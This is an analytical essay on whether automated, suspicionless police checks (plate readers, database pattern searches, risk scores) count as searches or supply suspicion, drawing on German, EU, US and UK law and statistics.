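In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig imagined the FBI releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm searches each hard disk for one secret government document that private people have no right to possess. If it finds the document, it notifies the FBI, and otherwise it deletes itself. It never makes a mistake or slows a computer down, and the computer's owner never notices it.

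Lessig did not think the Fourth Amendment gave a clear answer. In 1791 a search of every house also meant broken locks and strangers reading private letters, so nobody had to decide which part was wrong. If the amendment protects people from disturbance, Lessig's hypothetical computer worm is harmless. If it protects their dignity, the state owes each person a reason before it checks her computer, even if she never finds out. If its purpose is to limit how thoroughly the state can enforce its laws, the worm is worse than the messengers of 1763, because the messengers could overlook things.

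The concern about enforcement also exposes a weakness in the dog cases, because legislators decide what counts as contraband. A worm that looks for a stolen military plan one day could look for a banned pamphlet the next with the same perfect accuracy, and under the reasoning in *Caballes* it would still not be searching anyone.

Courts have since seen programs that resemble the worm. In *United States v. Crist* (2008), investigators computed a digital fingerprint of every file on a man's hard disk and compared the fingerprints with those of known child abuse images. The government argued that nobody had looked at the files, but a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that the procedure was a search. Geofence warrants raise the same question on a far larger scale, because Google had to run each query over every account with Location History, about 592 million in all. In 2024 an appeals court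 called these warrants general warrants because each query searched all those accounts. On Posner's view, almost none of the account holders had grounds for complaint.

Posner's premise can also be used against the government. If a computer doesn't count as a person when the police use it, it shouldn't count as one when a customer uses it. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the law professor Matthew Tokson criticised the courts for treating data that people give to a company's automatic equipment as if they had told a person, as *Smith v. Maryland* did with dialled phone numbers. Tokson argued that people who expose their data only to machines have not given up their privacy, so the police need a justification to obtain the data. The Supreme Court has since limited the third-party rule in *Carpenter*, though on other grounds.

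### Eight million plates a month

The German Federal Constitutional Court has answered this question both yes and no for the same technology, the automatic number-plate reader. The device photographs each passing car, turns the picture into letters and digits, and compares them with a list of plates that the police are looking for. The state of Hesse told the court that a comparison took about a second. The device held at most nine plates in its temporary memory, so new plates soon overwrote the old ones. The list contained 2.7 million plates from Germany and other European countries.

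In March 2008, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Erfassung von Kraftfahrzeugkennzeichen* treated an automated licence plate check as an interference with a driver's rights only if the police did not compare the plate immediately or did not delete it at once and without trace. In the court's view, the danger to a driver began only when her plate was stored where officials could use it, because until then she was anonymous. Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein still lost the case because their laws allowed checks without a specific reason and did not properly define the lists used or the purpose of the checks.

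The 2008 rule applied to a driver in Bavaria who sued to stop the state from reading his plates. He had a second home in Austria and drove about 25,000 kilometres a year. *Automatisierte Kennzeichenerfassung; Eingriff in das Grundrecht auf informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (2014), the judgment in his case by the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, describes 25 systems that photographed cars from behind with an invisible flash. Of these, 22 were fixed, mostly on motorways. In the summer of 2011 the systems read about eight million plates a month and reported 40,000 to 50,000 hits, of which 500 to 600 were genuine.

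So only about one reported hit in eighty was correct. The Humanistische Union puts the share of false hits at 98 per cent for Bavaria, and 92 per cent for Baden-Württemberg and 93 per cent for Hesse in 2017. It explains that the plate readers confuse the letter I with the digit 1 and the letter O with zero. If such errors were spread evenly across all plates, a Bavarian commuter who passed a camera twice on each of 220 working days would have been falsely flagged two or three times a year.

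Every false hit showed a plate to a human being, so it might count as a search under Kerr's test. The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court found an interference but upheld the law. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht disagreed about the interference, because the officer only compared the picture with the list entry and deleted the case if they differed. He had neither the power nor a reason to look up the owner, and only wanted to correct the machine. The driver's own plate was on no list, so the judges concluded that he faced no interference at all and did not examine whether the Bavarian law was constitutional.

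A strong practical objection to the "no" side is that without an interference, a person has no right to defend and the state needs no special statute. Eight million checks a month would then have interfered with the rights of only the few hundred drivers the police were looking for, who were the least likely to know about the cameras in advance.

The driver then took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which reversed its earlier position in December 2018. In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the judges decided by five votes to two that the check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the camera reads. They kept an exception for data that a system picks up for purely technical reasons and deletes immediately, when the authorities have no interest in them. That exception doesn't cover plate checks, because the police can find the wanted car only by checking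 all the others, which gives them a specific interest in each one before they know the result.

The judges added that each driver may continue undisturbed only if the police files contain nothing against her. She is subject to the measure even if she feels nothing. They contrasted this with a speed camera, which measures a car's speed and takes a picture only if the driver is speeding.

The argument from police interest is more convincing than the one about conditions. A driver passing a speed camera is also allowed to continue undisturbed only if the machine finds nothing wrong, but the court sees no interference for drivers who keep to the limit. The two devices differ because the speed camera doesn't identify anyone until there is a reason to. Austria's average-speed cameras have to read every plate to work, so on the court's reasoning they interfere with every driver's rights, although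 the risks of driving could justify this.

### What the change of mind required

Having recognised an interference, the court found that it carried considerable weight. It considered the check less serious because plates are public, the comparison takes a fraction of a second and drivers who don't match suffer no consequences. The secrecy and the huge number of people who had given no reason for a check made it more serious.

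The Federal Constitutional Court therefore required, by six votes to one, an objective and limited reason for such checks. A concrete danger is enough, but the legislature can also allow checks in typical dangerous situations that it defines, or where the police are particularly likely to find the people they want. A general wish to find everyone on a wanted list is not enough. The judges called speculative checks at any time and place "fundamentally incompatible with the rule of law". They made an exception for risky activities, which could cover a search for uninsured cars.

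The checks must also protect something of at least considerable weight, which can include valuable property, and the police may compare plates only with entries relevant to the reason for the check. If they had facts suggesting that someone would attack Brandt's station, they could read plates around it and look for people connected with such a threat. They could not also search for every stolen car in Europe without a separate reason. They must record why they are using the readers, partly because the drivers will never hear about the checks.

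The court accepted Bavaria's plate checks within 30 kilometres of the border, as compensation for open borders, but rejected them on transit routes throughout the state because the law did not define these routes closely enough. It let most of the provisions it faulted stay in force until the end of 2019 at the latest. Recognising that the checks affect the rights of drivers whose plates produce no match therefore did not end the use of the technology, but it allowed those drivers to challenge the law in court.

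### Before anyone runs a query

Botta objects to a step that comes before the kind of check at issue in the 2018 decision, the permanent merging of police data. In his opinion for the Berlin parliament on its police bill, *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, he argues that when the Constitutional Court ruled on Hesse and Hamburg in 2023, it had in mind police who join databases for a particular occasion. The Berlin bill instead allowed police to keep the data joined permanently. It set conditions for each analysis but none for joining, linking and preparing the records beforehand. He considers this interference serious enough by itself to make the provision unconstitutional.

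In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*, the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) had already listed "super-databases" among the most problematic parts of an earlier federal bill. The objection is also consistent with the October 2024 ruling on the Federal Criminal Police Office. If the police need a forecast before they may store a suspect's basic details in their shared network, it would be odd if they could add a witness to a permanent pool without meeting any requirement.

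Supporters of the platforms can answer with the Federal Constitutional Court's own rulings. The police already hold each record lawfully, and pooling the records gives officers no new information until somebody runs a search. In 2010 the court even let companies store everyone's phone records without a specific reason. In 2023 it accepted that purpose limitation alone can justify the lightest analyses, so merely merging records should not need a stricter justification.

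The answer holds for copying, but merging also means deciding which records concern the same person, and a wrong match creates a new false statement about someone. Kurz and colleagues object that the constant re-evaluation of the pool in Hesse requires no specific occasion. They cite press research reporting that the police responded to the 2023 judgment by hiding some hits from the roughly 2,000 officers who use the system, while the software went on processing the same data. Posner would presumably see no problem in this. The reasoning of 2018 supports the opposite view, because the police put these records into the system to check them.

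The comparison with phone records also fails in an important respect. The court accepted the storage of those records because they were kept in separate stores and deleted by a fixed date, and a police platform has neither safeguard unless the law adds it.

Botta is therefore probably right that merging is an interference, but his view of how serious it is seems less secure. If the police had to wait for an identifiable danger before joining their files, they would have to sort out millions of names just when they had no time for it. Rules on whose records may be pooled and when those records must be removed would meet most of the objection and hinder the police less.

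### Where the "no" side holds

| Check | What stays after a non-hit | What a false hit leads to | Does the "no" side hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed camera that photographs only speeding cars | Nothing about the driver | A fine that the driver can contest | Yes |
| Plate check with instant deletion | Nothing an officer can read | A glance at the plate, then deletion | For the harm to the driver, nearly; for the need for a statute, no |
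| Drug dog | Nothing | Officers open the car | Only if the dog is very reliable |
| Passenger records | The booking, for up to six months | An official examines the traveller's data | No |
| Link or pattern search in a police pool | The whole record, ready for the next search | Possibly questions to neighbours or an employer | No |
| Risk score for individuals | A score, unless the police delete it, and the record | Possibly closer surveillance | No |

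Storage matters most. When the Bavarian driver did not match, the camera system deleted its record a moment later. When software searches a police pool, it discards only the result, so the chemistry teacher's records stay in the files and the next officer's query covers her again. At Hesse's rate of use, the software could check her about sixty times every working day if each search ran over the whole pool.

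The argument that no one is searched when only a machine looks also needs a clear line between hits and non-hits. A plate check has one, because a plate is either on the list or not. A risk score doesn't, because the software scores everyone and an official chooses the cut-off. If the official lowers it from 90 to 80 points, people who scored in between come under suspicion although nothing about them has changed. A search by meaning has no clear line either, because it ranks every witness statement by how close it is to the query.

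Errors weaken Posner's argument because a false hit leads a person to look. They need not defeat it, since a false hit in Bavaria drew only a few seconds of an officer's attention to the driver. Justice David Souter, who dissented in *Caballes*, cited tests in which drug dogs reacted wrongly in 12.5 to 60 per cent of cases. A false reaction by a dog usually lets the police search the whole car, so dogs can do more harm than Bavaria's cameras did, even with a lower error rate.

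Secrecy affects a driver's ability to challenge a check more than it affects the harm the check does. A driver who never learns of a check loses no time and suffers no embarrassment, but she also can't correct a mistake or go to court. The court responded in 2018 by requiring the police to record their reasons, which at least gives the data protection officer something to inspect. It did not require the police to notify drivers, even after a hit, unless the police took further action.

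A test that finds a search only when a human sees the data can miss the harm that follows a match. Suppose a program compares customers with a police list and blocks the accounts of those who match. Even if nobody ever reads the names, a woman blocked because of her date of birth can't pay her rent. Kerr could call the block a seizure and demand a justification for it. He would then have to accept that a machine can intrude on someone without any human looking, at least when it acts on what it finds.

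## Can a computed pattern count as suspicion?

Suppose the officer who heard the vague rumour from the bar had a lawful basis for her search, and the software puts a man named Vogt at the top of its list. He has hired a van four times this year, his phone was near the station on three evenings, and he has changed his number twice. Nobody had mentioned Vogt to the police before. The officer wants to watch him covertly, which requires specific facts that point to him. She has to decide whether the search has supplied them.

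### What someone did and what people like him do

Lawyers who doubt that a computed pattern can count as suspicion distinguish a person's own conduct from his membership of a group. Brandt mixed chemicals in a garage, which he chose to do and which is hard to explain innocently. The police selected the 11,004 men in 2001 by religion, age and origin, which showed nothing about what any of them was doing. Vogt's case is harder because hiring a van is his own conduct, but it is lawful and counts against him only because of what some other people did after hiring vans.

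Some systems rely on features that aren't conduct. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a British justice ministry project to predict who will kill. The documents listed information on mental health, addiction and self-harm, and officials expected such "health markers" to have significant predictive power. The ministry said the project was only research and used data on people with at least one conviction. Even if the markers predict violence, a person who once harmed herself has done nothing that the police should hold against her.

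According to Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, American courts have consistently found that a statistical likelihood put forward by humans is not individualised enough to meet even the most permissive standard. Berman asks what should happen when a model known to be 80 per cent accurate predicts that a particular car is carrying drugs. A judge who followed these rulings would forbid a search that would probably succeed, although New York's officers could lawfully make street stops that mostly turned up nothing, as long as they could name a suspicious movement.

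Courts accept a DNA match, which is also a matter of probability, because it concerns a trace that somebody left at the scene. So the objection is that Vogt's van hires are not a trace of any plot, not that the analysis uses probability.

### The circle

An intervention threshold is supposed to protect people before the state looks at them closely, but in a pattern search the police go through everybody's records first and then cite what they found as the reason for investigating one person further.

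Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, explains why this weakens the American standard. Courts developed reasonable suspicion for officers who faced strangers. Such an officer had only what Ferguson calls "small data", a few separate facts and little knowledge of the suspect, so he had to watch what the suspect did. Requiring specific facts restrained him because he had so few. An officer with access to networked databases has plenty, since they hold something about almost everyone. Ferguson concludes that the standard then serves to justify unreasonable stops instead of protecting people from them.

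The reasoning need not be circular, because the police could have one reason for searching the pool, such as the facts of a case, and a separate reason for singling out Vogt. The German court's scale already calls for the first, and Justice Jackson's opinion in *Chatrie* calls for something like both.

The reasoning becomes circular if the police defend a search by pointing to what it found, because a search has to be lawful on what the officer knew when she started it. It also becomes circular if she checks a hit against the data that produced it. If she opens Vogt's file, finds the four van hires and notes that they confirm the software's result, she has counted the same facts twice. A real check needs information the software didn't have, such as what the hire firm remembers about the loads.

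If courts accepted such results as sufficient, software could meet the conditions of existing statutes in more and more cases. The change in the standard for intervention that Singelnstein and Dankenbring fear could come about this way, without any parliament voting to lower a threshold. Trapp called the whole debate "the measurement of suspicion", which fits the problem well because a measurement looks like something an officer reads off, while suspicion is a judgement she has to defend.

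### Probable or explainable

Scholars disagree about how much a flag should count toward suspicion. In an earlier article, *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, Ferguson considered treating a forecast as a "data-driven tip", which courts could examine as they examine reports from informants and anonymous callers. Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, discusses programs that learn from government data to identify people who are probably involved in crime. American law requires officers to consider all the circumstances. Rich argues that a program can't do this because it uses only the kinds of information it was trained to use, while a person can always consider one more relevant fact. He therefore thinks a flag alone can't amount to suspicion.

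Programs that pick out suspicious people were not yet part of ordinary policing when Joh (2015) reviewed Ferguson's and Rich's work together in *What Big Data Means for the Fourth Amendment*. Rich's argument fits the software of that time better than today's, because a language model can take account of an unexpected remark in an officer's notes, which a program with a fixed list of inputs could not.

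Better software does less to answer the objection in *Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017). The article describes a hypothetical "Contraband Detector" that picks out homes likely to contain illegal weapons and is right 80 per cent of the time. It gives the police an address in New York but no reason, and it uses more than a hundred variables, so the officers don't know which ones mattered. Brennan-Marquez thinks a judge should refuse the warrant because the police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, so that the judge can compare their explanation with the best innocent one.

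Knowing the reason for a flag isn't always enough. Suppose that 80 per cent of households using ten times the average amount of electricity are making drugs. The link is easy to understand, but a keen cook or someone who runs a computer server at home could fit the pattern just as well, and the percentage doesn't help a judge tell them from the drug makers. Brennan-Marquez reads the 1979 case about the tavern customers the same way. He thinks the police would have lost even with a study showing that 51 per cent of the people who spent their afternoons there had links to drugs.

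He gives several reasons for insisting on an explanation even when a bare prediction would be more accurate. A judge who sees the reasoning can notice whether it depends on race, religion or membership of a political group. Requiring an explanation also preserves the presumption that lawful behaviour is innocent, because the police have to overcome the account the suspect would give if she were in the room. And officers who know they will have to explain themselves tend to be more careful beforehand. He adds that if accuracy were all that mattered, machines might soon have to supervise judges.

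Drug dogs are hard to reconcile with this view. A dog can't explain its reaction, yet in 2013 the Supreme Court allowed police to rely on a dog's training record. Brennan-Marquez answers that a reliable dog's reaction has hardly any innocent explanations, whereas most patterns in data have several.

A reply, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), accepts that probable cause involves more than probability but disputes his account of machines. It objects that the imaginary detector hides flaws in the argument and that policy should be based on how machines really work. The reply has a point, because police can choose a simpler program, such as a points system with six published criteria, which is easier to explain than many officers' intuitions.

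In Germany, Timo Rademacher argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (2020) that legislators should consider letting software detect suspicious behaviour wherever it works well enough, provided that humans remain accountable. He hopes that it could also reduce the discrimination in human policing. But he sees a drawback if it succeeds, because near-perfect enforcement would force democracies to decide whether to preserve some freedom to break the law. Greater accuracy would not answer Brüning's objection that the technology helps to determine what counts as suspicious.

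### The same odds from a tip and from a score

A hunch has never been enough in law, so a computed score has to be judged against the kind of evidence that is. Supporters often compare the score with an officer's hunch instead, and say that a well-calibrated score is better evidence. A score is well calibrated if, for example, one in five of the people who receive a score of 20 per cent turn out to be dangerous. Such a score does have advantages over a hunch. It has been tested, it treats two people with identical records alike, and a log can preserve what went into it, while nobody keeps such a record for hunches.

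Suppose the police could identify Vogt in two ways. In the first, an informant they know, whose reports have been right one time in five, says he saw chemicals in a garage that Vogt rents. In the second, the software gives Vogt a well-calibrated score of 20 per cent. (No real system could produce such a reliable score for terrorism, because attacks are too rare to learn from.) Either way, there is a one-in-five chance that Vogt is preparing an attack.

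The informant's figure is also a statistic about a group, his past reports. The difference appears once the police learn something new. Suppose 20 of every 100 people with Vogt's score are dangerous, and the police learn that he works as a courier. If 60 of the 80 harmless people are couriers but only 2 of the 20 dangerous ones are, then 2 of the 62 couriers with his score are dangerous, and Vogt's chance of being dangerous drops from 20 per cent to about 3. The score is still well calibrated, because calibration only means that the figure is right on average for everyone who receives it.

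His job makes little difference to the informant's report, since delivering parcels doesn't explain chemicals in a garage. An empty garage would refute the report, and the police can check whether it is empty.

The legal scholars David Enoch and Talia Fisher, in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2015), describe this contrast in terms of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different if the fact it is used to prove had been different. If there had been no chemicals, the informant would probably not have reported any. The software would still have given Vogt the same score, because it used his van hires and phone records and had no information about the garage.

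Informants also lie, for money or revenge, and an anonymous caller is worse because nobody can hold him to account. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop had a gun. Officers found a man there who matched the description, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court held that the search was unlawful because the officers had no reason to suspect him apart from the call. The caller had described the man correctly but gave no reason to believe he had a gun. A bare score has the same defect, because every record behind Vogt's score could be accurate and the police would still not know how he is connected with a plot.

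A score can still be a good starting point. If the officer finds out that Vogt is not a courier, the chance that he is dangerous rises to 18 in 38, or nearly half, and she has reason to ask more questions. Some American scholars want courts to fix a percentage for each threshold, which would at least make the police apply the same standard everywhere. Under German law, a percentage alone would probably not settle Vogt's case. A one-in-five chance of a bombing is more than enough, but an identifiable danger also requires specific facts, and the officer would have to explain why vans, evenings at the station and new phone numbers point to an attack rather than a delivery round.

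### Why a flag is hard to contest

A defence lawyer can ask an officer what she saw and why it worried her. Rückert (2021), in *Mit künstlicher Intelligenz auf Verbrecherjagd*, listed three obstacles to questioning a reason that comes from a learning system: nobody can follow its methods, it can repeat human prejudices, and people overestimate its reliability. Rohrbach finds that the German federal bills still leave protection against discrimination, human control and effective remedies unresolved.

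The most useful recent ruling on opacity is a CJEU judgment of February 2025 on credit scoring. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling does not govern the police, who fall under a separate directive with wider exceptions. But it is hard to see why someone should get a better explanation for being refused a phone contract than for being put under surveillance. Trade secrecy is an issue in policing too, since Palantir treats the workings of Hesse's platform as a trade secret.

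When a program learns its criteria, it can be unfair in ways that its designers did not choose and cannot easily remove. In June 2025 *MIT Technology Review* and its partners reported on Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. After the city corrected this, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often in a live trial, and Amsterdam dropped it. The case concerns welfare, but few police forces have tested their software so openly. Amsterdam's trial shows that a model that passes a fairness test on old cases can still be unfair on new ones.

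Skewed records are the better-known problem. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that nearly three-quarters of British police forces had used software to predict crime, and at least 11 had used it to predict the behaviour of individuals. Amnesty argues that the records come from practices such as stop and search, which fall disproportionately on Black people. The report gives better evidence about the data the programs use than about how much that data distorts a particular result. Still, a person who wants to contest a high score may find that each entry behind it is true. If officers stopped him six times, for example, he may object that they would have stopped someone else in another district only once, but nothing in his own file can prove that.

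Officers could catch many errors by checking a flag before acting on it, but some don't. The *Washington Post* examined 23 American police departments with detailed records of face recognition and reported in January 2025 that 15 of them had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The count includes any department that did this at least once, so it doesn't measure how often it happened. An officer can at least check a match by comparing the two photographs, but she can't check a risk score that way.

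In a 2023 study by Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Dutch police officers testing a mock forecasting system followed advice that matched their own intuition. Adding an explanation did not increase their trust. This suggests that officers don't blindly obey such systems, but it also makes human review less useful as a safeguard, since an officer who already distrusts a neighbourhood will tend to accept flags that agree with her.

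European law forbids decisions with adverse legal effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless a statute allows them with safeguards. Rückert noted in 2021 that it was still unsettled when a decision counts as "solely" automated. In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself the decision if a bank draws strongly on the score. The directive that governs police data processing contains a similar rule. If courts applied the same reasoning there, an officer's routine signature would no longer exempt a measure based on an automated flag from the ban. The passenger data ruling already requires a manual check by objective standards.

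### What the EU's AI Act forbids and allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Several of its rules directly concern the police.

| Use | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will offend solely from a profile or personality traits | Banned | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage | Banned | Since 2 February 2025 |
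| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions for listed aims | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Face searches in recorded material | High-risk, normally with approval by a court or authority | From 2 December 2027 |
| Other risk assessments and profiling of individuals by police | High-risk, with duties on data quality, logging and human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |

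The ban on crime prediction has nearly the same effects as Brennan-Marquez's view. The act's preamble says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and lists nationality, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of features that are not enough to judge them on. Software may still support an assessment based on facts linked to a crime, so it could help the police assess Brandt, whom the informant had already connected with a threat. The police could not lawfully use it to predict from van hires and phone data alone that Vogt will commit a crime.

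But the ban is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses the word "solely" and concludes that the act doesn't prohibit crime forecasting as a whole. Forecasts about places are generally outside the ban. A police force might also argue that its program falls outside the ban because one of its fifty features is an old conviction. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban but are not binding, as the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* points out. The national security exception may also entirely exempt a state that treats the search for Vogt as preventing terrorism.

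Wendehorst observes that the rules on live face recognition set conditions for its use more than they prohibit it. The police may look for victims of certain crimes and missing people, for suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, and for people connected with a specific, imminent threat to life or a genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In urgent cases, the police may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. Officers may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. So on the Friday morning, they could search the concourse for Brandt's face, but not for passengers who merely seem suspicious.

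The ban on scraping covers systems that build or enlarge a face database from pictures collected indiscriminately. It is less clear whether the ban also covers a police force that sends one photograph to an outside company such as PimEyes.

In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for police systems from August of that year to December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. It left the policing bans in force and added bans concerning sexual images. Authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since August 2025, but by early 2026 none had announced any action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

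Public authorities have longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems already in use into line, unless the design of those systems changes significantly after December 2027. If hessenDATA counts as high-risk, as Pfeffer expects of such tools, Hesse could run it for over three more years before these duties apply.

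## What searching without suspicion finds and what it costs

Both sides of the legal dispute rely on factual claims that the courts mostly did not test. Judge Haas assumed that the 2001 profile search made the student from Duisburg safer, and the court assumed in the census judgment that people who feel watched stay away from demonstrations. Researchers have since studied both kinds of claim, but seldom for the software German police now use.

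### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 80 million are planning attacks. A program screens everyone and flags 99 per cent of the planners but only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which is far better than any real system could do at this task. It flags 990 planners and about 80,000 other people, so only about one flag in 82 is right.

Now suppose the police run the same program on 10,000 people they picked because of earlier facts, such as contact with a known bomb-maker, and 500 of them are planners.

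| Group searched | Planners in it | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million people | 1,000 | 990 | about 80,000 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 people chosen on earlier facts | 500 | 495 | about 10 | 98% |

The program is equally good in both cases. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of targets in the group before anyone searches it. Rohrbach complains that the German federal bills do nothing to stop officers from searching the whole haystack for one needle, and the base rate is the best statistical reason to worry about such searches.

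The example poses a problem, however, for anyone who wants a threshold, because the small pool leaves out half of the planners. Those are the careful people whom supporters of early searches worry about most. The example also assumes that the police already have facts good enough to form a pool in which one person in twenty is a planner, and gathering those facts takes a lot of ordinary detective work.

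A list on which 1.2 per cent of the names are right can still be useful, because it raises the chance that a given person is a planner from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 82. If the police had an equally good second test based on different information, they could run it on the 81,000 names and keep about 980 planners and 80 others. But a program that reread the same files would repeat many of the same mistakes. Checking the names by hand, at one working day each, would occupy about 370 officers for a year. Whether the list is acceptable depends mostly on what happens to the 80,000 wrongly listed people in the meantime.

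Some searches of whole crowds produce hardly any false hits. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in London scanned about 3.1 million faces and raised just over 2,000 alerts, of which the force counted ten as wrong. Wanted people were rare in those crowds too, but the software wrongly flagged far fewer than one in a thousand faces, because comparing a face with a photograph is easier than guessing what someone intends. Bavaria's plate readers did the same kind of matching less accurately, and only about one in eighty reported hits was genuine. The problem of false hits is therefore worst for pattern searches and risk scores for rare crimes.

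The stage at which the law applies the threshold also matters. In Hesse the police need a reason to open a search, but the search then covers the whole pool. If the rumour from the bar is true, there is one plotter. In a pool of a million people, the program in the example would produce about 1,000 false flags and at most one correct one. A more solid tip would make it more likely that there is somebody to find, but it would not shorten the list unless it also gave details the officer could search for. Limiting whose records the software may use shortens the list directly. The arithmetic therefore supports the German court's advice on restricting the data more directly than a stricter trigger.

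### What street searches find

Britain has the best figures for comparing searches with and without suspicion, because its police use both and must record the results. In the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025), officers in England and Wales carried out 522,670 searches that required reasonable suspicion, and 15.0 per cent ended in an arrest. They also carried out 5,572 searches under section 60, which lets them search anyone in an area where the police expect serious violence, and 3.6 per cent of those ended in an arrest.

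Arrests are a crude measure, because an officer may search someone for a knife and arrest them for cannabis. The Home Office therefore also records whether the outcome was linked to the reason for the search.

| Search | Suspicion needed? | Outcome linked to the reason | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches on suspicion | Yes | 24.1% | 70.4% |
| Drugs | Yes | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Offensive weapons | Yes | 12.1% | 80.3% |
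| Terrorism (section 43) | Yes | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Expected violence (section 60) | No | 3.1% | 90.3% |

Section 60 is about weapons, so it is fairer to compare its searches with searches on suspicion for offensive weapons than with all searches on suspicion, about three in five of which are for drugs. Many people carry drugs, and officers can often smell them. Critics of section 60 often cite the wider comparison, 24.1 against 3.1 per cent. In the narrower one, suspicion makes a find about four times as likely, which is still a large difference.

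The terrorism searches are more awkward for defenders of a suspicion threshold. Officers needed suspicion for each one, yet they found what they were looking for less often than in the searches without suspicion. There were only 120 terrorism searches that year, so a few more finds would have changed the percentage noticeably. The most likely explanation is again the base rate. Hardly anyone on a British street is carrying items for an attack, so an officer with a reasonable suspicion will usually be wrong.

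Police forces also record the link between search and outcome unevenly, and the Home Office does not give that part of its data its highest quality label. Arrest rates depend on what a force does with the people it catches. The Police Service of Northern Ireland's *Stop and Search Statistics* (2026) reports arrests in only 7 per cent of cases for the year to March 2026, although nearly three-quarters of the searches were for drugs.

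Section 44 of the Terrorism Act, the old power that Strasbourg condemned in *Gillan*, did much worse than any of these. Police used it about 101,000 times in the year to March 2010. Roughly one search in 200 led to an arrest, and none of the arrests was for terrorism. Police used its stricter replacement 149 times in the year to March 2018 and not at all in the next seven years, according to the Home Office. They evidently found that they could do without the 101,000 searches, though that doesn't prove the searches were pointless.

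Defenders of such searches say their purpose is deterrence. If people leave their knives at home because they might meet an officer, a search that finds nothing is a success. In 2016 Home Office analysts studied Operation Blunt 2, a surge in weapons searches in London that began in 2008. They compared the boroughs where searches rose most with those where they rose least, and detected no effect on crime. Matteo Tiratelli, Paul Quinton and Ben Bradford studied ten years of London data in *Does Stop and Search Deter Crime?* (2018) and concluded that any effect was probably marginal at best. Neither study can rule out a short, local effect in the hours after a stabbing, which is when section 60 is supposed to help. The New Law Journal's *Stop and search by the numbers* (2026) summarises an article by Neil Parpworth, who sees a tension between political calls to expand these searches and evidence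 that searching works best when the police target it tightly.

Targeting need not rely on an officer's own suspicion, though. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff used records of New York's street stops to estimate how likely each stop for a suspected weapon had been to find one. In more than 40 per cent of these stops, the chance was below one per cent. The police could have found most of the weapons by making only the 6 per cent of stops that a statistical model rated highest, and the racial disparity would also have shrunk. This is the best evidence for scores in the debate. But it concerns only people an officer had already noticed, so it shows that a model can sort suspicions better than officers do, not that it can find a suspect among people nobody has noticed.

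### Phone records in bulk

Intelligence powers have no hit rates to compare, so the evidence comes from reviewers who read secret files and asked what the data had contributed.

After the Snowden disclosures, the US government said that surveillance had helped in 54 terrorism cases. Twelve of these involved the National Security Agency's programme for collecting Americans' phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, examined those twelve and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a "concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The programme had arguably led to an unknown suspect once in seven years, a taxi driver in San Diego who sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might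 have found him anyway. The records mostly added detail about people the FBI already knew, or reassured officials that a foreign plot had no US connection.

Two of the five members opposed the recommendation to end the programme, partly because they thought such reassurance was worth having. It lets investigators move on to other work, and counting only foiled plots leaves out that benefit.

Six months later the board reported on a different programme, which collects the communications of particular foreigners abroad from American companies. It found about thirty cases in which this surveillance had revealed previously unknown terrorists or plots. The comparison favours targeting, but the programmes also differed in other ways. The second gave analysts the content of messages, while the first showed only who had called whom.

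Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies. The agency could now request them only after showing reasonable suspicion about a starting number. According to a later study by the board, this version cost about $100 million over four years and twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. So requiring suspicion did not make the method effective. Plotters had probably moved to encrypted apps, which leave no call records with a phone company.

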